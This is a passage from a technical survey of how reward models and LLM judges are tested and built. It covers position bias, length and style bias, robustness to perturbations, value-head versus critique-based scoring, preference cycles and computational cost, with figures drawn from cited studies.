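Unlike the tests described so far, consistency tests don't need reference labels, because they compare a model's choices only with each other. Researchers change something that should not affect which response is better, such as the order of the responses, and check whether the model's choice changes. If a judge model picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, at most one of its verdicts can be right, and researchers can tell this without knowing which response is better.

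A model that gives every response the same score would pass every consistency test and still be useless. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library for testing judge models, therefore checks that scores stay stable when an edit keeps the meaning and move when an edit changes it.

A value-head model scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses can't affect its scores. Repeated runs give the same score, apart from tiny rounding errors, because the model doesn't sample text. Length, formatting and wording can still affect the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several surface features that such models may reward, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and words copied from the prompt. Judge models and critique-based models can be sensitive to all of these. Their verdicts can also vary between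 runs, and order can matter whenever the input contains two or more responses.

### Order of presentation

In June 2026 Norman and colleagues reported about 541,000 judgments by 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks. Human experts chose the better response in MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, the labels for JudgeBench's 350 items depend on objective correctness, and people verified the clear-cut pairs in RewardBench. The usual way of loading RewardBench puts the chosen response first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. The team shuffled the order to prevent this.

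The study measures the effect of order in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the responses swap places. Position bias is the gap between 50% and the win rate, over both orders, of the response shown first. Suppose a judge flips on 20 of 100 pairs. If it always picks the response shown first on those 20, that response wins 60% of all presentations, and the position bias is 0.10. If it always picks the response shown first on 10 of them and the one shown second on the other 10, the position bias is zero, although the judge is no more reliable on those pairs.

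| Judge model | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

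The average flip rate was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the same models might do better in normal use.

The direction of position bias can depend on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked whichever summary came second in 273 of the 329 pairs where swapping the order changed its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, the same model picked the first response in most runs on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but on the summaries it chose the second position in 794 of the 908 pairs where order changed its verdict, and the first position in only one. A low position bias on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a low bias on another task.

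The standard remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. This removes any overall advantage for one position, but *OSCAR* (2026) points out that it can also make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose a judge's quality scores for two responses differ by 1, which means a 73% preference for the better one under the Bradley–Terry model, and coming first adds 2 to a response's score. The better response then gets 95% when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61% instead of 73%. On one dataset, *OSCAR* estimates that averaging reduced Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to 54% of what it was after a proper adjustment for position. This matters if a developer uses the averaged probabilities to decide which pairs are clear enough to keep.

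### Why repeatability does not show validity

Norman and colleagues also gave each judge the same pairs three to five times, at the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which was above 0.95 on MT-Bench for eight of the 17 judges in this test. Two of the eight, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had a position bias above 0.10.

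Repeating a judgment reveals random errors, because they differ from run to run, but it doesn't reveal systematic errors, which recur each time. For example, a judge that always picks the first response is perfectly repeatable but provides no information about quality. Value-head models are repeatable by design, so their repeatability is not evidence that they are right. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge's consistency and its agreement with people as separate properties for the same reason.

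Ties may have inflated the position bias of 0.192 reported for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, a bias that high would require flips on at least 38% of pairs, twice the 19% reported in the same study. Whatever the true figure, nearly all of Qwen's flips must come from the change of order, because its verdicts barely changed when the same input was repeated. On JudgeBench, it flipped on 37% of pairs with a repeatability of 0.979. MiniMax M2.7 had a lower repeatability of 0.888 on MT-Bench, so some of its flips would probably have happened without any swap.

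*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) compared seven judge models with eight "typed decision models", which are much cheaper judges that give a probability for each choice. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, compared with 91 to 98% for the 2026 judge models. But all eight had a position bias, while none of the 2026 judge models did.

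A judge's agreement with labels can also vary widely between benchmarks. In Norman and colleagues' full results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (their abstract gives the largest shift as 14). One reason is that the judges' kappas are close together on MT-Bench, ranging from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so small differences on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. The benchmarks also test different things, since MT-Bench uses expert preferences as labels and JudgeBench uses correct answers.

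Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, but by only about 10 points on RewardBench. When two labels are equally common and there are no ties, this gap equals the judge's error rate, so the smaller gap on RewardBench mostly reflects easier pairs.

### Length and formatting

Value-head models can learn from their training data to favor longer responses. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier count in which the longer response was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Models trained on such data showed a stronger preference for length than was present in the data.

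*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh correctness. It pairs correct responses with wrong ones, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. In one example, the wrong response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum entanglement instead of superposition. One value-head model scored the correct short answer 4.48, the same answer with the wrong term 4.47, and a longer wrong answer 4.66.

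Each prompt has correct and wrong responses in three styles each, which makes nine comparisons. The correct response is more elaborate in style than the wrong one in three "easy" comparisons, matches it in three "normal" ones, and is less elaborate in three "hard" ones. A model that always preferred the more elaborate style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For the 183 chat prompts, it inserted factual errors, and people checked that the correct responses were correct and that the errors were present. The labels for code and mathematics came from unit tests and reference answers. GPT-4o also restyled the responses, so any error it added or removed while doing so would make a label wrong.

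| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024), chat only | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| The same model, all subjects | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested in 2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, extra reversed pairs (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
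| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score in 2024, but it did much worse than guessing on hard chat pairs. The implicit preference model in SOLAR has the opposite bias, favouring plain, short responses, so it does best on the "hard" pairs.

Newer models can avoid this weakness. The best average in the table is 96.0%, from Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 series, well above the 2024 record of 70.1%. In March 2026 *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reported an average of 88.2% for a critique-based model with 8 billion parameters. But ordinary training on an older public dataset still produces the old pattern, as the Gemma model shows.

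The last row shows an attempt by Wang and colleagues to correct the bias by weighting some training pairs more heavily. Accuracy rose 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell 14.0 points on easy ones. It did not improve on normal pairs, so the model favored elaborate style less but was no better at finding errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the more elaborate response is the worse one. If it is the better one in 60% of pairs, the original model would get 69.5% right and the corrected one 66.8%. The correction raises overall accuracy if misleading pairs are in the majority, which may happen in reinforcement learning, when a language model learns to produce whatever style scores well.

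Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judge models, with a correlation between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for every model. That is surprisingly low, since longer responses often contain more useful material and human voters tend to choose them. They used one prompt template and one measure of the bias, and they caution against generalizing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* planted cues such as extra length in the responses and found that the 2026 judge models still responded to length, more than the cheaper models did.

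### Typos, synonyms and translations

RM-Bench tests only two features of style. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) applied ten kinds of change to RM-Bench pairs. Five affect the prompt: emphasis marks around the main instruction, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, an irrelevant web link, and typos. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, added length, Markdown, translation, and translation combined with added length and Markdown.

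The study measures changes in confidence, meaning the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the correct choice. This can reveal a weakness before any choice flips, such as a fall in confidence from 90% to 60%, which doesn't change accuracy.

To see whether a fall could be due to chance, the team used a sign-flip test. If typos had no systematic effect, each pair's confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall, so falls on eight pairs out of eight would have a probability of 1 in 256. The full test also takes the size of each change into account. It flips the signs of the changes at random, *B* times, and counts the number of times, *c*, that the result is at least as extreme as the real one:

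$$p = \frac{c + 1}{B + 1}, \qquad \text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average fall in confidence}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}$$

An average fall of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 20 gives an effect size of 0.25. The team also adjusted the significance threshold, because ten tests per model would produce some false positives.

On the chat pairs, 22 of 26 models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one change. Zang and colleagues write that 21 failed on both kinds of change, but their detailed results show significant falls of both kinds for only 15. Translation affected all 22, synonyms 20, an irrelevant link in the prompt 13, and added length alone only four. Resistance to the styles in one benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to other changes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B does very well on RM-Bench but had effect sizes of 0.45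 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation.

Some of these falls may be reasonable, because many RM-Bench chat responses differ by only a few words, and replacing a technical term with a synonym could obscure the error that makes one of them wrong. Confidence fell less on mathematics and code, and the study describes the models as robust there. But the 2024 models got little more than half of RM-Bench's code pairs right, and when a model is close to guessing, its confidence can't fall much.

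The team then trained language models with ten of the preference models, five with low and five with high effect sizes, using both clean and altered data. GPT-5 compared the results. The larger a preference model's effect size, the worse the language model trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a Spearman's rho of −0.881. This is suggestive evidence at most, because picking preference models from the two extremes makes a high correlation more likely and the labels came from a model.

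### When style should count

People often have good reasons to care about style. Headings make long instructions easier to follow, and a user who asks for a brief answer should get one. Longer answers can also contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that penalizing length in all cases can remove useful content, and that preference models tend to rely on several related features, each of which is some evidence of quality.

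A correlation between length and score is not a fault in itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a Spearman's rho of 0.61 between response length and one older value-head model's scores on RewardBench 2, which a correction reduced to 0.07. A correlation of zero would be the right target only if length were unrelated to quality on those prompts.

A model can prefer Markdown and still get every hard pair in RM-Bench right, as long as formatting never outweighs a factual error in its scores. This is a reasonable requirement for questions with correct answers, but it doesn't show how much formatting should count between two correct responses. To determine that, people have to judge the altered responses too. Stiennon and colleagues did this with edited summaries and found that their preference model chose improved but shorter versions less often than people did. That gap measures length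 bias better than the model's preference for length alone, because it excludes the part of the preference that people share.

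## How value-head and critique-based models score responses

The order of two responses can affect a critique-based model that reads both at once, but not a value-head model. This and other differences come from how each kind of model turns text into a score. *Generative Reward Models* by Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) includes a short prompt that can illustrate each design: "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

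### One number per response

A value-head model receives the prompt followed by response A as a series of tokens. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates these lists layer by layer. Each update can add information from earlier tokens, so the last token's final hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response.

An ordinary language model's output layer turns this list into a score for every token that could come next. The value head turns it into a single number:

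$$r = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

The *h* values are the final hidden state, and the model learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* in training. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose this one has only three, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, and *b* is 0. If A's hidden state is (0.5, −1.2, 2), its score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. The model then processes the prompt again with response B. If B's hidden state is (0.9, −1, 0.5), its score is 0.8. The gap of 0.7 gives a predicted 67% chance that people prefer A.

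The value head starts with random weights. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss on labelled pairs then adjusts both the head and the language model beneath it, so the hidden states change too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* explains that other types of labels need different losses. For ratings, developers can use the squared difference between the score and the rating. For labels of "correct" or "incorrect", they can convert the score to a probability *p* and use a loss of −log *p* for a correct response and −log(1 − *p*) for an incorrect one.

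Ranking *n* responses takes *n* passes through the network and a sort. The passes can run at the same time, and the model writes no text.

### A critique followed by a value head

A value-head model has to make its whole assessment in one pass. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that this limits accuracy, and they built CLoud, a model that writes a critique before scoring. CLoud keeps the word-predicting layer and adds a value head beside it. For response B, it might write that the animals live in the ocean but the user asked for two, not three. The value head then scores B from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, response and critique. CLoud critiques and scores A separately, so neither critique compares the two responses.

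Training has three stages:

1. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, writes a critique of every response in the training data, and the base model learns to reproduce these critiques.
2. The newly trained model writes its own critiques of the same responses, which replace the larger model's.
3. The team adds a value head and trains the whole model on its own critiques, using a joint loss.

$$\text{loss} = \text{Bradley–Terry loss} + \lambda \times \text{critique loss}$$

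The critique loss is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens in both critiques, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. This loss keeps the model from losing its ability to write critiques while it learns to score. The weight λ sets how much the critique loss counts, and the team chose it by trying several values.

The second stage trains the value head on CLoud's own critiques, because the larger model's critiques are not available in use. Training the value head on the larger model's critiques instead made CLoud less accurate. Llama-3.1-405B also chose the better response in each training pair, so CLoud learned to predict a model's preferences rather than people's.

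Because CLoud samples its critiques at random, its score for the same response can change from run to run. Averaging over *N* critiques reduces this variation:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\text{prompt}, \text{response}, \text{critique}_i)$$

Suppose three critiques of each response lead to scores of 1.2, 1.8 and 0.9 for A, and 0.7, 1.4 and 0.6 for B. A ranks first on average, with 1.3 to B's 0.9, but with a single critique of each, A could have scored 0.9 and B 1.4.

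### A critique followed by a written verdict

Other models have no value head and write the verdict as text. Mahan and colleagues' model reads both ocean answers together, compares them and ends with the letter of the better one, A or B. One trained version wrote that A lacked detail but that B named three species when the user had asked for two, and it chose A. An untrained judge model credited B with a more comprehensive list.

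To train such a model, the team had it write critiques of labelled pairs and kept those that ended in the right choice. The loss then covers both the critique and the verdict:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{critique}) - \log P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{critique})$$

Another version used direct preference optimization, treating critiques that led to the right choice as chosen and those that led to the wrong one as rejected.

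Selecting critiques by whether their verdict is correct lets bad critiques through, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Generative Verifiers* when they trained models to check mathematics solutions. They gave the model that wrote their training critiques a correct solution to compare against, which made errors easier to find.

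A written verdict can still provide a finely graded score, because the model assigns a probability to each possible token before writing one. If the ocean critique ends with an 80% probability of "A" and 20% of "B", the log-odds are log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This is the score gap that would give A an 80% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and colleagues' model evaluates one solution at a time. Its score is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct, averaged over 32 critiques.

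In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each before a 20% discount, but the solution charges only $8 for both. A value-head model scored this solution 0.999. The critique-based model worked out that the price should be $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. This example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often critiques help.

Probabilities also help when the verdict is a rating. Suppose a model rates responses from 1 to 9. It gives response A a 40% chance of a 7, 35% of an 8 and 25% of a 9. It gives response B a 45% chance of a 7, 35% of a 6 and 20% of a 5. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the average is 7.85 for A and 6.25 for B. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the most likely ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B.

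They also found that a critique removes much of this information. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without a critique and 0.002 with one. Once the model has written a critique favoring A, it is almost certain to choose A. The remaining uncertainty is about which critique the model will write, so measuring it requires sampling several critiques.

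### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Training on selected critiques teaches a model to imitate them, while reinforcement learning lets it try different lines of reasoning and rewards those that end in the right verdict. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods. The model first learned to imitate reasoning by stronger models, such as o3, that justified the labelled choice. It then wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of +1 for choosing the labelled response and −1 for choosing the other.

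RM-R1's instructions divide prompts into reasoning tasks and chat. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and code, the model first solves the problem, then compares the responses with its own solution. For chat, which would probably include the ocean question, it writes weighted criteria and compares the responses on each. The reward depends only on the letter the model gives as its final choice, so poor criteria receive the same reward as good ones if they lead to the right choice.

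*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aimed for longer reasoning, up to thousands of tokens. An existing reasoning model wrote several assessments of each pair, and the team trained on the longest one that reached the labelled verdict. They expected longer assessments to reconsider more often. In one example, the model leans toward recipe B because recipe A is cut off, then notices that B uses the wrong kind of soy sauce. Because long assessments are repetitive, a second stage refined them with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. In a version with six verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse", the model also earned 0.5 for choosing the right response but the wrong strength of preference.

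Both teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same pair by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the label is A and three of four attempts choose A. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right attempts get 0.5 each and the wrong one gets −1.5. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 gives the same results. If all four attempts agree, each gets 0, so the model learns only from pairs on which its verdict varies.

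### Turning verdicts into a ranking

A model that only picks the better of two responses needs an extra step to rank more than two. The simplest method is to compare every pair and count each response's wins. With four responses, a perfectly consistent model produces win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Win rates are misleading if responses face different opponents, since winning two out of three comparisons means more against strong responses than against weak ones. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with only three earlier ones to save time, so it fits Bradley–Terry scores, which account for opponents' strength. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores and win counts give the same ranking.

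A response that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting Bradley–Terry score, because a higher score always makes its record more probable. Fitting scores to the model's verdict probabilities instead of wins and losses avoids this, as long as none is exactly 0 or 1. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked language models this way in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found that using probabilities made the scores more accurate.

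Hong and colleagues skip the fitting step during reinforcement learning. They add the margins by which a response beats other responses to the same prompt, subtract the margins by which it loses, and rescale the total. If a response beats two others by 2 and 1 points and loses to a third by 1, its total is 2 before rescaling.

### How cycles arise

Comparing answers in pairs can produce cycles of preferences that no ranking can match. Suppose a third answer, C, describes five ocean animals in detail. A model might prefer A to B because A follows the instruction exactly, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C is more informative.

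Chance can also cause cycles, even when one true ranking exists. If three responses are equally good and every verdict is a coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so cycles occur 25% of the time. If each response's true score is one point above the next, each beats the next 73% of the time and the top one beats the bottom one 88% of the time, so cycles occur 13% of the time. With gaps of three points, they occur 0.4% of the time.

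Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three language models. Its preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when those models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 21 to 23% of prompts in every case, not far below the rate for coin tosses.

Some inconsistency is systematic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b's choices in moral dilemmas and found inconsistencies that remained when the prompt and order stayed fixed. Groups of items departed from the overall ranking together. If judgments of responses behave the same way, repeating each comparison would not remove the cycles.

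Position bias causes some cycles too. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judge models compare school texts and student essays in both orders, and counted a tie whenever the order changed the verdict. Pure cycles almost disappeared, at 0.0% for every judge on both datasets. In 4 to 29% of trios, however, A tied with B and B with C, but A did not tie with C. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, treat this pattern as a contradiction and filter it out. Brocai and Becker argue that it can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Their argument is more convincing when a tie means "too close to call" than when it means "equally good".

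When every comparison has a winner, the number of cyclic trios follows from the win counts alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from 1940s statistics:

$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i(s_i - 1)}{2}$$

The first term counts all trios. The second counts the trios without a cycle, because each of these has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with *sᵢ* wins does so in *sᵢ*(*sᵢ* − 1)/2 trios. The coefficient of consistency is 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ, where *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible value of *T*, which is 2 for four responses.

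| Win counts | Cyclic trios | Coefficient of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same coefficient, but only the first of them has a clear winner for best-of-n selection. In the other, the top three responses form a cycle, so the choice depends on how the developer breaks ties. As with other consistency tests, a high coefficient doesn't show that the ranking is right.

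### The cost of comparing

Comparing every pair of *n* responses takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for 16 responses. Judging each pair in both orders doubles this to 240, and sampling five critiques per comparison requires 1,200 critiques.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout tournament, which takes less compute when only the best response is needed. Each comparison eliminates one response, so 16 responses need 15 comparisons over four rounds. However, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If a model picks the better response 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the best of 16 survives all four rounds only 41% of the time.

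| Method | Model runs for 16 responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value head | 16, with no text to write | Score for each |
| CLoud, one critique each | 16 | Score for each |
| CLoud, eight critiques each | 128 | Score for each |
| All pairs, one order | 120 | Full ranking |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | Full ranking |
| Knockout, one order | 15 | Winner only |

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to critique and score one response at a time, without comparing it to another. Most preference data contain choices between two responses, not scores, so the model learns to score from these pairs. It writes four critiques, each with a score, for each response in a pair. A score for the chosen response gets a reward of +1 if it is above the rejected response's average and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response gets +1 if it is below the chosen response's average.

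Suppose people chose A in the ocean example, and the model scores A 8, 7, 9 and 6 and B 5, 7, 8 and 4. The averages are 7.5 and 6. Each of A's scores earns +1 if it is above B's average and −1 otherwise, so only the 6 earns −1. Each of B's scores earns +1 if it is below A's average, so only the 8 earns −1. When people called a response much better, each score must clear the other response's average by an extra point. The team also tried using the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward, but training collapsed because the model kept widening the gap between scores after it had the order right. The training labels were about 21,000 human choices, excluding the weakest preferences.

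IRPM needed eight runs per prompt when Song and colleagues used it to train a language model with eight responses per prompt. *Reward Reasoning Model*'s method needed 32, because it compared each response with four others. The comparison with 32 slightly overstates the saving, since comparing every pair of responses once takes only 28 runs. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours in training the language model. A value-head model was faster than either.

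IRPM's written scores tied on 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging eight scores per response reduced this to 0.47%, but scoring 16 responses then takes 128 runs, more than the 120 needed to compare every pair in one order. Averaged scoring takes fewer runs than pairwise comparison only when there are more than 17 responses, or more than nine if each pair is compared in both orders.

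## Critique-based and value-head models compared

Critiques take time to generate, so a critique-based model has to be more accurate than a value-head model to be worth the extra time. Leaderboard scores can't be used to tell whether critiques improve accuracy enough, because the models also differ in size, base model and training data. A few teams have trained both kinds from the same base model on the same preference pairs, with mixed results.

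### Same base model, same pairs

Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud, which writes a critique before scoring a response, with an ordinary value-head model. On RewardBench, CLoud was 4.65 percentage points more accurate with an 8-billion-parameter base model and 5.84 points more accurate with a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller CLoud model also beat the larger value-head model on the chat and safety pairs.

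The benefit was smaller in best-of-n selection. When each model picked the best of 16 responses, CLoud's picks had a win rate 1.84 points higher than the value-head model's at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points higher at 70 billion. Llama-3.1-405B both judged the responses and labelled the training pairs, so the result shows agreement with that model, not with people. CLoud was also trained on more information, since the value-head model's training data included Llama-3.1-405B's choices but not its critiques.

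CLoud's lead depended on training the value head on CLoud's own critiques. Training it on the larger model's critiques instead lowered RewardBench accuracy by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 points at 70 billion. At the smaller size, this version did about a point worse than the ordinary value-head model. In best-of-16 selection, the losses were 3.31 and 1.56 points, which outweighed CLoud's gains over the ordinary model at both sizes.

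In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train their model, Critic-RM, on its own critiques, which they filter first, instead of on critiques from a stronger model. They report accuracy gains of 3.7 to 7.3%, but that range covers comparisons with both standard reward models and judge models, so it doesn't isolate what the critiques added.

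Human-written explanations gave the opposite result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses, mark how strong their preference was, and write a justification. The team trained several preference models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 of these pairs. One was an ordinary value-head model, one learned to name the better response, and one learned to write a justification before naming it. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

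| RewardBench category | Value-head | Choice only | Justification, then choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.5% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Hard chat | 80.3% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Safety | 90.5% | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| Reasoning | 97.9% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Average | 91.5% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

Performance dropped 1.5 points when the model chose between two responses instead of scoring each one, and another 1.9 points when it wrote a justification first. The best value-head version, which was also trained on ratings and the strength of each preference, reached 94.1%.

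Nearly all the gap between the value-head model and the model that wrote justifications comes from the reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code. The two models average 89.4% and 89.2%, respectively, on the other three categories. Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations written for general prompts may not carry over to specialized subjects. The annotators explained their preferences in free-form comments, and a model that imitates such comments doesn't necessarily learn to work through a proof or trace a program.

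### Longer reasoning on the same human data

Hong and colleagues tested this more directly with Think-RM, which generates at least a thousand tokens of reasoning before it chooses an output. They used about 6,000 pairs from the same human-labelled dataset and a smaller base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also trained a value-head model and a model that wrote about 100 tokens per pair, imitating the annotators' justifications.

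| Test | Value-head | Imitates human justifications | Think-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, held-out pairs | 75.6% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| HelpSteer3, all | 71.9% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| HelpSteer3, general | 70.7% | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| HelpSteer3, code | 72.9% | 75.2% | 80.3% |
| HelpSteer3, science and engineering | 69.6% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 80.7% | 76.3% | 85.2% |
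| RewardBench, safety | 76.4% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 59.5% | 59.3% | 72.3% |
| RM-Bench, code | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.7% |

On HelpSteer3, a newer and more varied collection of human preferences from similar sources, Think-RM led the value-head model by only 1.4 points, and the lead came entirely from code. The two models tied on general prompts, and the value-head model was slightly better on the other two domains. Think-RM led by 6 points on the held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, but there are only 352 of them, so that lead amounts to 21 more correct choices.

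The model that imitated human justifications did worse than the value-head model on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, as it had with the 70-billion-parameter base. Think-RM did better than both. So when a problem has a right answer, the critique has to include the steps for working it out.

The setup probably favours Think-RM a little. Its examples of long reasoning came from QwQ-32B, a larger model, and the team dropped every pair on which QwQ-32B failed to reach the human choice in ten attempts. All three models trained on the same remaining pairs, but a value-head model doesn't need example reasoning, so it could have trained on the dropped pairs too.

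The largest reported difference between the two designs is in mathematics. *Kimi k1.5* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes training a value-head model and a reasoning model on about 800,000 examples each. Both received a question, a reference answer and a response, and judged whether the response was correct. In manual spot checks, the value-head model was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning model 98.5%. This task can require recognizing that *x*² − 4 and (*x* + 2)(*x* − 2) are the same answer, which is easier to do in steps. The models were judging correctness rather than predicting preferences, so the 14-point gap is weak evidence of which design would better predict people's choices between two essays.

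### Trained models against general models

Two studies from October 2026 compare models that differ in more than design. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 6,858 votes from a site where people request a website, try two versions built by unnamed models, and pick one. They trained a value-head model from Qwen3.5-9B on 20,160 earlier votes and compared it with judge models. In some tests the models received only the websites' code, and in others they also received a recording of an AI agent clicking through each site.

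With code alone, the value-head model matched 68 to 70% of the votes, depending on how much of the code it was given, and Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6%. With recordings, Gemini 3 Flash rose to 69.1%. The paper gives the value-head model's accuracy as 70.2% in one place and 70.8% in another, so it led by either 1.1 or 1.7 points.

The value-head model had the advantage of being trained on votes from the same site as the test votes. The judge models had no such training, and the study did not train a critique-based model on the same votes. Chi and colleagues also chose their judge models partly for low cost, so stronger ones might close the gap. Still, the test votes were newer than the training votes and concerned more advanced websites, so what the value-head model had learned remained useful for at least a short time.

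General models did much better on legal questions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks for *LEGALREWARDBENCH*. Annotators wrote scoring criteria for each task, and a program or a language model scored the responses. Annotators then checked every pair, and the team kept only those on which the annotator agreed with the automatic result.

Claude Opus 4.7 led with 86.9%. The best specially trained models were a critique-based model, at 78.3%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has a value head, at 78.1%. Claude beat the Skywork model by 15 points on legal knowledge, such as reciting a statute, but by only 3 points on analysing facts and evidence. A very large model has probably memorized more law than one with 8 billion parameters, so this comparison tests knowledge at least as much as design.

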